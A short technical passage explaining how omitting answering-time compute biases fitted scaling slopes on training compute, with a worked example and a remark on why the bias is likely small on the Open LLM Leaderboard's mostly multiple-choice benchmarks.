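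Leaving answering-time compute out of a fit biases the slope on training compute if the two rise together. For example, suppose a tenfold increase in answering-time compute adds 5 points, and developers use ten times as much of it for every hundredfold increase in training compute. The fitted slope would then be too steep by 2.5 points per tenfold increase in training compute.

This bias is probably small on the Open LLM Leaderboard, because four of its six benchmarks are multiple choice and are mostly scored from the probabilities of the answer options, without any written reasoning. For the same reason, the leaderboard's slopes don't measure how much a reasoning model would gain from being larger.
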